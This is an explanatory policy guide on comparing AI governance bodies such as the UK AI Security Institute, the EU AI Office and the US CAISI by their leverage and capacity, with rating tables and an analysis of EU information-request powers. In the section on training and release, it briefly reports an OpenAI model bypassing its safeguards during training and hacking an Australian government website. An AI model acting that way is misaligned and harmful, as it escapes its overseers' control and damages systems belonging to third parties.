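# How to compare AI governance institutions by their leverage and capacity

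## The institutions, and the difference between leverage and capacity

AI governance institutions are bodies that shape how companies build, test, release and use advanced AI. They include the companies themselves, government institutes that test models, agencies that control chip exports, regulators, the European Union and other international bodies, and private groups that examine models from outside. Many are only a few years old, and a body's title or mandate is a poor guide to what it can make happen.

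The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the EU's AI Office, two of the best-known institutions, show the difference between leverage and capacity. The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced models, and the institute has become good at it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But no law requires companies to give AISI their models, so it can test only those they choose to share. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) under the EU's AI Act. It can request evaluations and impose fines, according to *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. But at least at the start, it lacked people to do the testing. *The global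 AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the think tank CFG, found that more than 100 days after its launch the office had neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. The survey does not show how many testers the office has now.

*Leverage* is the ability to change what another actor does or discloses, through law, contracts, control of a needed resource, or reputation. *Capacity* is the staff, money, expertise, computing power, security clearance and independence needed to use leverage. AISI is strong in capacity, while the AI Office is strong in leverage.

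In September 2026, AISI lost some leverage while keeping its capacity. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the GPT and Claude models, to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request from unnamed sources, and a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The interruption was partial. AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it did not get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, as its director acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee, described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The request did not reduce the technical staff of over 100 that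 AISI claims on its website, but it left them with fewer models to test.

An institution's capacity can give it leverage, though. Some AI companies told CFG that they had chosen to work with AISI because it did the best work, but CFG calls this evidence anecdotal. Leverage that rests on reputation may not survive a dispute, a change of government or a partner's withdrawal. Legal power usually lasts longer, but if a body can order an evaluation and has nobody able to judge the result, it must take the company's word for it or hire someone who can.

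### Six kinds of body

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, belong first on the list of governing institutions, even though they are also governed. They hold the models, write their own safety policies and decide who sees a model first. Founders and investors create these companies, which answer to boards, shareholders and the law of the countries they work in. Anthropic is one such developer, and the government of its home country (the *home government*) has power over it that other governments lack.

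Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief on the British, American and Japanese institutes, found that all three were technical, had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and had no regulatory powers. The British institute, AISI, answers to ministers. In July 2026 the prime minister moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and works with developers by voluntary agreement.

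The same department also houses the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls under powers from Congress and can refuse a licence to ship advanced AI chips abroad. Export-control agencies like this one don't need cooperation from the company that wants the chips, because they hold a chokepoint, which is a resource that others need and few control. The secretary of commerce therefore oversees both this agency, which does not test models, and the testing agency, which cannot compel cooperation. A comparison needs to specify whether it is rating the agency or the department.

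Regulators apply law to companies within a country or a state. They get their powers from legislatures and answer to ministers, to courts or, in a few cases, directly to voters. California's attorney general, for example, is elected and is responsible for enforcing the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. Other places have no single AI regulator. The UK left AI to the regulators of each sector, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that some members of the House of Lords now want to reverse that choice.

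Above the level of the state, an institution's power depends almost entirely on whether its members have given it the authority to bind them. The EU's members have done so, and the main example is the AI Office, which the Commission established in January 2024 and which answers to it. Most international bodies and groupings can only bring countries together and urge them to act. In October 2026, 20 countries and the EU jointly called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) welcomes the statement but describes it as just a call to action.

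The last group is independent evaluators, non-government organisations that test models or examine a developer's practices. A prominent example is METR, a Californian non-profit founded by the researcher Beth Barnes. It answers to its own board and needs a developer's consent for any access beyond what the public has. If a company refuses, METR can rely only on its reputation and any rights a contract gives it, whereas a government institute at least has the backing of a state.

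### Five things a body can have leverage over

Calling a body "powerful" is not much use unless you say what it has power over. Five objects of leverage cover most of what these institutions try to do.

- *Model information* is what a developer knows about its model and outsiders do not, e.g. test results, safeguards and past incidents. A body has leverage here if it can get the developer to disclose it.
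- *Evaluation* is hands-on testing of the model. The question is whether a body can obtain the model, how early, and with how much access.
- *Rules* are the standards that developers must meet, or in practice feel bound to meet. Leverage over them includes the ability to write them and to override someone else's.
- *Enforcement* means making a developer bear a cost for breaking a rule, or stopping it from training, using or releasing a model.
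- *Cross-border reach* is the ability to change what companies and governments do outside the body's own territory.

An institution that is strong in one area is often weak in another. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. This deep access gives CAISI no means of punishing a developer whose model does badly.

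Who a duty falls on matters as much as what it covers. In October 2026 the UK government said it would look at mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the duty might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. The government would then learn much more about attacks than about the models.

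### From training to release

A body's leverage also depends on when it can act. A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called *weights*. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. During and after training, the company's staff test the model and may use it for coding or research. This internal use can last a long time, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

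In a *pre-deployment evaluation*, an outside body tests the model before the public gets it. Developers often release a model in steps, first to selected customers and then to everyone. After release, a developer can change, restrict or withdraw the model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but not if it publishes them, because anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy.

Export controls apply at the start of this sequence, because training requires chips. AISI and CAISI do much of their work between training and release. The US government has also exerted control at the release stage. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Regulators mostly act later, once a product is on the market or something has gone wrong.

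A model can cause harm before it is released. An OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website of health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even a thorough evaluation in the last weeks before release would have come too late to prevent this.

Open-weight releases also limit what a government can achieve by restricting who may use a closed model. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, the restriction gains the government some months before comparable hacking ability is available for download.

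### Who needs the comparison, and for what

The same facts about a body can support different verdicts, depending on the decision at hand.

Before creating a new power, a legislator needs to know which leverage is missing and which body could use it. This question arose with the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Commons in late November 2026. Lord Tarassenko sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single new regulator for cyber resilience. AISI has the advantage of already having testers. But it has so far relied on companies' trust, and CFG warned in 2024 that a body which both enforces rules and works closely with companies may find that trust hard to keep.

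The legislator also has to establish what a proposed power amounts to, and commentary is not enough for this. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require tests of their models. *Cyber security* (Miller) describes an AI clause in the same bill that lets the government gather information after an incident involving loss of control of an AI agent, but leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. Both are opinion pieces, and they may be describing different provisions. A comparison of institutions would give a very different account of British formal power (what the law entitles a body to do) depending on which piece it relied on.

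A funder can buy capacity directly, but leverage only indirectly, if at all. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, The Straits Times reported, but the money doesn't oblige any developer to give the institute access to a model. A smaller evaluator that already has an agreement with a developer, but too few staff to use it, might do more with a much smaller sum.

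Governments choosing partners should care most about durability and reach. Britain is offering AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The offer is valuable to a state with no testers of its own, but that state would be relying on an institute whose access to American models Washington interrupted for 17 days. A partnership with the EU would offer a large market and binding law, but perhaps less help with testing. The better choice depends on what the government lacks, and some will want both.

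A journalist often has only one sentence to check, such as the Straits Times' description of AISI as testing the most powerful AI models before their release. This fairly describes AISI's routine work, but AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, and developers participate voluntarily. The journalist can ask which models the institute received, at what stage, and who could have refused.

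## Setting up the comparison: the question, the ratings and the evidence

To compare a dozen institutions, you have to ask the same questions of each and record the answers in the same form. Otherwise, the best-known ones will tend to rank highest. The procedure has five steps.

The comparison starts with a task specific enough to break into parts. "Make AI safe" is too broad, because almost every body contributes to it and none can complete it. To stop the release of a model that fails a safety test, for example, someone has to obtain the model before release, test it, decide what counts as failing, and order the developer to hold it back. These parts show which objects of leverage matter, here evaluation, rules and enforcement, plus cross-border reach if the developer is abroad.

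The next step is to fix a date for the comparison, because an institution's access and powers can change quickly. AISI had less access to American models on 1 October 2026, during the interruption, than it had two weeks later. A fixed date also helps separate existing powers from planned ones. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that Australia's prime minister announced, on 10 November, a regulator that would have the power to impose "significant penalties", but that the government was still writing the legislation. The regulator therefore had no formal power on that date.

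The next step is to choose the unit to rate, which can be an agency, a department or a whole state. A good default is the smallest body that can make the relevant decision. In the US, that means rating CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security separately rather than the Department of Commerce as a whole.

The comparison should list bodies by what they do rather than what they are called. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviews proposals for new international bodies and sorts them into seven models by function, including building scientific consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. The same functions help to check a list of national bodies. If nobody on the list can enforce a restriction, either the list is incomplete or there is a gap in governance. The list should also include anyone who could block the task, such as the developer's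 home government.

The last step is to fill in the table, which has one cell for each pairing of a body with an object of leverage. Ten bodies and five objects make 50 cells, and four ratings in each would require 200 judgements, most of them irrelevant to the task. It is better to fill only the cells that the task needs and leave the others blank, meaning unrated rather than zero.

### The four ratings

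Each cell holds four ratings from 0 to 3. The scale and the ratings below are new. The ratings are judgements based on public evidence, not official scores.

| Level | Formal power | Demonstrated use | Capacity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No law, contract or agreement entitles the body to act | No documented case | No staff or money for the task | The leverage has lapsed or is about to |
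| 1 | The body has an agreement or arrangement, but the other side can refuse | One or two cases | The body can handle a small share of cases, or must take the company's word for most results | One outside party can suspend the leverage, and the body has no legal remedy |
| 2 | The body has a binding right with a serious gap, e.g. it covers only some developers | Repeated cases, with important exceptions | The body can do the work itself, but not for all the important cases or not in time | The leverage would survive a dispute with a company, but not a change of government or a partner's withdrawal |
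| 3 | The body has a binding right that covers the whole task, with a penalty for refusal | Regular use with all the main developers, including one that resisted | The body can do the work itself, in time, for the cases that matter most | The leverage would survive a dispute, a change of government and a partner's withdrawal |

A single score would hide which of the four is missing, and the remedies differ. A legislature can raise formal power by passing a law, and a funder can raise capacity, but neither can do much about a foreign government that might withdraw its cooperation. One rating can also be high while another is low. A body that persuades companies to do things no law requires would rate higher on demonstrated use than on formal power. A new regulator may have a strong law behind it but no record yet.

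However, capacity limits how much formal power an institution can use. Suppose a law lets a regulator test every new frontier model before release, but developers release twelve a year and the regulator has enough staff to test only three. Its formal power is 3 and its capacity is 1. If the question is what the regulator could do this year, its formal power also counts as 1, because nine of the twelve models will be released untested.

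Developers who don't know which three models the regulator will pick have a reason to take care with all twelve, but only if they expect the three tests to be good. The deterrent therefore depends on staff too. The regulator could also hire outside evaluators, but this counts as capacity only once it has the money and the evaluators are available.

### Where the categories come from

Scholars of government have long distinguished the right to act from the means to act. Christopher Hood, a British political scientist, set out four basic tools of government in 1983. *The Policy Instrument Approaches* (2017), a summary from the International Public Policy Association, defines them. *Nodality* is a position at the centre of social and information networks. *Authority* is the official power to command or prohibit. *Treasure* is money, or goods that can serve as money. *Organisation* is a stock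 of people, skills and other resources. In these terms, AISI has plenty of organisation and treasure but very little authority.

Information is the tool that matters most for frontier AI, because developers know far more about their models than any government does. *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (Hood and Margetts, 2007) gives more space than Hood's original book to how governments obtain information. But Hood's scheme is a list of what a government has. It does not cover a company that holds most of the information, money and skill itself, or a second government that can interfere.

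Hood (2007), in *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers*, also identifies a strain of research that counts forms of institution as tools. That approach would work badly here because it would group AISI and CAISI together as safety institutes without showing that only CAISI belongs to the home government of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Comparing institutions on cross-border reach and durability requires a theory about relations between states. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks concentrate power in a few hubs, which some states can exploit. A state can use a hub to gather information about others (the *panopticon effect*) or to cut them off (the *chokepoint effect*). Hubs usually form for commercial reasons, since each new user has a reason to join the network that most others already use. SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks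 arrange international payments, grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions by 2016.

To exploit a hub on its territory, a state also needs suitable laws and agencies, as Farrell and Newman show with two networks. In financial messaging, the US and its allies could watch payments and cut countries off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the US could make companies hand over information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut off another state. The size of the American market can't explain this difference, because both cases involve the same country.

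The leading American developers are plausibly hubs in this sense. A foreign institute that wants to test their models before release must go through them, and Washington can obstruct this. The theory is about states coercing others abroad, so it is less useful for assessing what a government can make its own companies do, and it doesn't help assess whether anyone can interpret a test result. The definition in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) further limits the theory to cases where an actor uses its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others "in a contained system". The system is not contained if other countries can turn to open-weight models from China.

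Independent evaluators fit neither theory well, because they are not governments and control no hub. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship between at least a regulator, a target and an intermediary, such as an auditor, that works between them. Regulators turn to intermediaries for what they lack, such as expertise, independence and access to the target. The arrangement can fail badly. Accredited auditors certified a Karachi factory shortly before a 2012 fire there exposed the weakness of private inspection. A companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), stresses how intermediaries are selected and by whom. The evidence on METR or any similar body should therefore include who chose it, who pays it and who can end the arrangement.

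The three-party model also applies to a recent British proposal. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a House of Commons committee wants a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI. AISI would be the intermediary, supplying technical evidence. Britain currently has the intermediary and the targets but no regulator for frontier models. The basic model does not describe this situation because it begins with a regulator that has already adopted a rule.

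### Ranking the evidence

Not all evidence deserves the same weight. From strongest to weakest, the usual order is:

1. *The text of a statute or contract.* This settles what a body may do, though not whether it has ever done it.
2. *Documented action*, such as a published test report, a fine or a refused licence.
3. *Official accounts*, such as a letter to a parliamentary committee or an annual report. A named official answers for them, but officials also like to present their own work well.
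4. *Company statements.* The company often knows the facts best and has the most to gain from how they look.
5. *Press reports from unnamed sources.* These may be the first sign of something important, and they may be wrong.

The order of sources changes a little with the rating. Only a legal text can fully establish formal power, but a single documented action is better evidence of demonstrated use than any statute. Opinion pieces are useful for finding relevant clauses in a bill, which then need to be read directly.

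The evidence about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how to apply the ranking. It is well established that AISI did not get the model, because its director, Henry de Zoete, said so in a letter to MPs. The reason is much less certain. In the part of the letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, de Zoete passed on Anthropic's statement that no organisation outside the US had the model. This explanation should count as a company statement, even though it appears in an official letter. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the White House request. But Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, about three weeks before Politico reported the request, and ITPro treats the request and AISI's lack of access as separate setbacks. A careful rater would therefore record the missing test in the cell as a fact and the American request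 as a possible cause.

It also helps to count sources rather than articles. Both of these accounts of the request depend on Politico's unnamed sources. ITPro asked the two companies for confirmation and had received no reply when it published. The British official's confirmation to Bloomberg added another source, which ten more articles repeating Politico would not have done.

### A worked cell: AISI and pre-deployment evaluation

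The task is to test new models from the leading developers before their public release. The ratings are for AISI itself, not the Cabinet Office or the British government, as of the first week of December 2026. AISI gets 1 for formal power, 2 for demonstrated use, 3 for capacity and 1 for durability.

Formal power is low because developers cooperate voluntarily. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warns that this does not guarantee access before release. The prime minister's recent appeal to developers doesn't change this, because he only asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street. The rating is 1 rather than 0 because AISI has what de Zoete calls "long-standing arrangements" with major developers. The government's clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience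 Bill would, by Smith's account, let ministers impose sanctions on developers that don't comply. It doesn't raise the rating because it is not yet law, and the power would belong to the government, which would still have to give AISI a part in using it.

AISI's record is better than its legal position. It routinely tests models before release. The main exception is Mythos 5.1, which ITPro describes as the first Anthropic model whose pre-release testing did not include AISI. There is also no documented case of AISI obtaining a model after the developer had refused, so its rating is no higher than 2.

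There is strong evidence of AISI's capacity. AISI says it has technical staff, and Business Standard calls it the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, a Greek news report, puts its annual budget at about £66 million, though a rating that depended on the exact figure would need AISI's accounts. Other organisations' use of AISI's tools is better evidence of its quality than its resources are. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national safety institutes and independent evaluators run their tests on Inspect, AISI's open-source software.

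AISI's weak point is its independence, and someone else could reasonably give it a 2 for capacity because of this. IAPS reports a criticism that the first safety institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Proof that AISI had softened a finding to keep its access would lower the rating to 2, but a worry that it might do so is not enough.

Durability gets a 1 because a request from the White House was enough to interrupt access, and AISI had no legal remedy. Diplomacy restored access. When Bloomberg asked Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was also "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation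 of models. Both remarks are consistent with a 1, because the rating describes how easily access could stop, not how likely that is. A British law would help against a reluctant company but less against Washington, because most of the leading developers are outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out.

### Three errors and how to spot them

People who rate a body's mandate instead of its record have usually read only its founding documents. If the grounds for a rating are full of "may", "can" and "will" and contain no dated event, the rating for demonstrated use should be 0, however impressive the powers are. Australia's planned regulator is easy to rate because there is no law yet. Regulators with a law in force are harder, because a real power to fine looks like an achievement. That power counts as demonstrated use once the regulator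 has fined somebody or there is evidence that a company changed its conduct to avoid a fine.

Treating a state as one actor is harder to avoid, because news reports do it routinely. The US request that developers hold back models from AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint, which is a different body from CAISI. On chips, members of Congress from both parties were pushing in November 2026 for stricter export controls than the administration was applying, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democrats had just won both houses, so the balance between Congress and the White House was about to change. A simple test is to replace the country's name with the name of the office that signed the letter or passed the law. If you can't, the cell isn't ready. If two offices want different things, they need separate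 rows.

The third error, caused by confidential agreements, is to assume that something did not happen because there is no public record of it. Outsiders often cannot see what a developer has promised an institute, or learn about every test. Some of CAISI's evaluations, for example, were of models that the public had never seen. A 0 is justified only if the event would have left a public trace. A fine on a large company almost certainly would, but a test under a confidentiality agreement might not. When an event might leave no trace, the better entry is "unknown", or a range such as 1–2 with a note on which document would settle the rating. Nor does the possibility that a secret agreement might contain a binding right of access justify giving AISI a 2 for formal power.

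## Information about models: who holds it and who can demand it

Only the developer sees a frontier model from the start. Its staff watch the training runs, including those they abandon, and keep the results of internal tests, including unpublished ones. They know which finished models the company has not released and what employees use those models for. Outsiders see the product and whatever the company tells them about it.

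Anyone other than the developer gets this information because a law entitles them to it, because the developer agrees to share it, or because somebody leaks it. The table below is a judgement of who got which information in early December 2026.

| What outsiders need to know | Who gets it by right | Who gets it by agreement, or because the developer publishes it | Who depends on leaks or gets nothing |
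|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The public, in summary; the AI Office, in more detail on request | Few outsiders | Almost everyone, for the full data |
| Safety tests of a released model | The AI Office, on request | The public, for the results the developer selects | The public, for results the developer leaves out |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Disputed for the AI Office | AISI and CAISI, for the models they receive | Everyone else |
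| Internal use of models | California, as summaries of the risks | Evaluators the developer invites in | Everyone else |
| Serious incidents | The AI Office and California | The public, if the developer discloses them | Everyone, for incidents the developer fails to notice |
| Security of models and test environments | The AI Office, on request | Institutes and evaluators, in part | The public, for most details |

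California appears in the row on internal use because its 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developers write these summaries themselves.

### What developers publish themselves

Most public knowledge about frontier models comes from *system cards*, which developers publish alongside new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models and their precautions more generally. These documents can be long and frank, and they often contain the only public account of a failed test. But the developer chooses the tests and decides what to leave out, so when a document reports no problems, readers can't tell whether the developer found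 none or omitted them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the average score had fallen to 40, from 58 a year earlier, partly because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens to models after release. The index measures only public disclosure, so a developer with a low score may still share a great deal with a government institute in private.

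### How a request under Article 91 works

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to formally demand documents or answers from a developer by sending a *request for information*. The power officially belongs to the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official online text of the provision, sets out the procedure as follows.

1. The office may start with a *structured dialogue*, a conversation with the provider before any formal demand. It can skip this step.
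2. The Commission may then ask for the documents that the AI Act obliges the provider to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its work.
3. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
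4. The provider "shall supply the information requested". Its lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they say.

The information a provider must hold depends on the model. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, so the requirements may differ between two models from the same company.

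Under Article 91, the Commission can ask only for information it needs to assess compliance, so it can't use the power for general research into AI. A request also has to specify the information required, so the Commission needs some idea of what the company has.

### The first requests

The AI Office used the power within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right. Mätzler founded a firm that acts as an EU representative for model providers, and he quotes the title of the document they received. The 29th was also a Saturday, an unusual day to send formal letters to dozens of companies. Mondaq does not explain its date, which may be that of a later batch or of the first public news.

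One group of requests, on safety and security, covered how developers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them and how developers monitor their use after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mondaq reports that the other group, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

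The sources also disagree about how many companies received each kind of request. Mondaq says the copyright requests alone went to more than 30. Virkkunen said about 10 companies received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, a Polish news report. Her figures fit the Commission's confirmation, reported by the Swiss financial site cash.ch, that it had written to more than 30 companies in all, so the total is a little over 30. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

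On 11 October Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, which suggests that nearly all the recipients of its requests replied. By early December there was still no public account of what they had said or whether the office was satisfied. Neither a request nor a review of the answers is a finding that a company has broken the law.

There is one sign that the formal power added something. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily, and that the office sent its requests after judging those documents insufficient. Constantin relays this report but had not independently verified it. It is still unknown whether the requests produced more information than voluntary cooperation had.

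The copyright requests will be easier to judge from outside, because the companies have to publish their summaries of training content. Anyone can check in a few months whether the missing ones have appeared. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these summaries should list the large public datasets the developer used. Answers about security will probably stay confidential, and the public may learn of them only if the Commission acts.

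### Does a "simple request" have to be answered?

Providers received a document titled "Simple request for information", which suggests that they could decline to answer. In EU competition law, a company can usually decline a simple request without penalty, but it must answer a request made by formal decision.

The AI Act makes the same distinction, but only for *AI systems*, the products built on models. *Article 75a*, added in 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office request information "by simple request or by decision". A simple request must state that the company has no obligation to reply, but that any reply must be correct. A decision must state the fines for incomplete or false answers and the company's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. The article applies to systems that the office supervises directly, such as a chatbot made by the same company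 as the underlying model.

Article 91, which covers the models themselves, makes no such distinction and says that the provider shall supply the information. The European Commission's *Article 101* removes most of the remaining doubt, because it allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request as well as for answering falsely. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to supply information, but the text of Article 101 does not support that figure.

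A provider of a general-purpose model therefore has to answer, whatever the letter's title. OpenAI might be free to decline a request about ChatGPT but have to answer one about the model behind it. The legal basis stated in each request would show whether a reply was mandatory. The August requests asked model providers about their duties as model providers, so the basis is almost certainly Article 91. A company that failed to reply would still have breached its duty, but it could contest a fine by arguing that the title misled it, since the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct.

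### Other ways to find out

Incident reports can inform a regulator of problems it would not have thought to request information about, because developers must send them without being asked. But the developer must first notice an incident and then decide that it is serious enough to report. A company with poor monitoring may report little simply because it misses incidents.

Employees can fill some of this gap. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, according to Mätzler. An employee can tell the office that a particular test report exists, which the office can then request under Article 91. Businesses that build on a model know less, but they can tell whether its documentation is missing or wrong. The Act gives them a right to complain, and a well-supported complaint can be the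 basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets a company facing a possible fine have outside lawyers and technical experts examine the European Commission's file after the company receives the preliminary findings. Anyone who voluntarily gave the Commission documents is taken to have agreed to this. The outside lawyers must keep the contents from their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases if disclosure would do too much harm, but a document that only five people had could still identify its source.

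Legislative hearings help get answers on the record. In a letter to MPs about Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, the AISI director disclosed something that might otherwise have stayed between the institute and Anthropic. A committee can ask questions that an institute might avoid to protect its relationship with a developer. But legislatures generally can't compel witnesses who live abroad, and a few hours of questions are a poor way to examine thousands of pages of test results.

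A government can also make disclosure a condition of buying a model. This needs no new law, and the contract can specify which documents the seller must provide and when. But the government has this leverage only as long as the developer wants the sale, and a small customer may have to accept standard terms. The purchasing department may also be unable to share what it learns unless the contract allows it.

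Safety institutes probably learn more about unreleased models than anyone else outside the companies, because they test some of them directly. Their agreements with developers are confidential, which makes it easier for a company to show them an embarrassing result. But a regulator in the same country may then have to ask for information that a public body already has. If an institute voluntarily gave its results to the AI Office, the developer's outside lawyers might also be able to read them under the Commission's rules on access to the file.

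### Four tests of an information power

These powers can be compared by whether they let a body find out about unreleased models, verify what it is told, share it with other authorities and publish it. The AI Office, CAISI and California differ greatly on these points.

The AI Office's authority over unreleased models is disputed. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing before release out of the office's reach. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. The office has a reasonable argument when the developer already has another model on the EU market, because that developer is already a provider and the way it contains experimental models could show whether it manages risk properly. But the exemption exists to keep regulators out of research, so a court might not accept this argument. The office's case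 is weakest against a company that has released nothing in Europe.

CAISI sees unreleased models by agreement, but a developer can withhold one. California's law covers such models through the summaries on internal use. The state can therefore learn that a developer sees a risk in a model nobody else knows about, but perhaps little more.

A company's answers are more reliable if it knows that someone can check them. The AI Office can demand access to the model, and the European Commission's regulation allows that access to include the weights, the source code and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the evaluators. This access would expose a false claim about what a model can do, but one about last year's training run is harder to catch because the evidence is in company records rather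 than in the model. The office can inspect business premises, but only in the EU and only in connection with AI systems.

CAISI can check claims about capabilities by running its own tests, but outsiders can't tell whether its agreements also let it examine internal records. California's law gives the emergency services office no right to test a model, so the state mostly has to rely on the developer's account, although the attorney general can sue over some false statements.

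The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement to protect it. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so they may not qualify. This would matter in an emergency, when the best information may be in Brussels and the best testers in London. California's more permissive law lets the state pass incident reports and risk summaries to the federal government. What CAISI can share, and with whom, depends on agreements that outsiders can't read, so a comparison should list it as unknown.

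None of the three can freely publish what it receives. Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it must protect business secrets, but a company can't make a document secret just by saying so. The Commission can require reasons for each claim. If it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it must tell the company and allow a week for objections. It can then overrule them in a reasoned decision.

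CAISI has published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but those models had open weights, so CAISI needed nobody's permission to test them. The evaluations are little evidence of whether CAISI is free to publish results from a closed American model. The reports California receives are exempt from its public-records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

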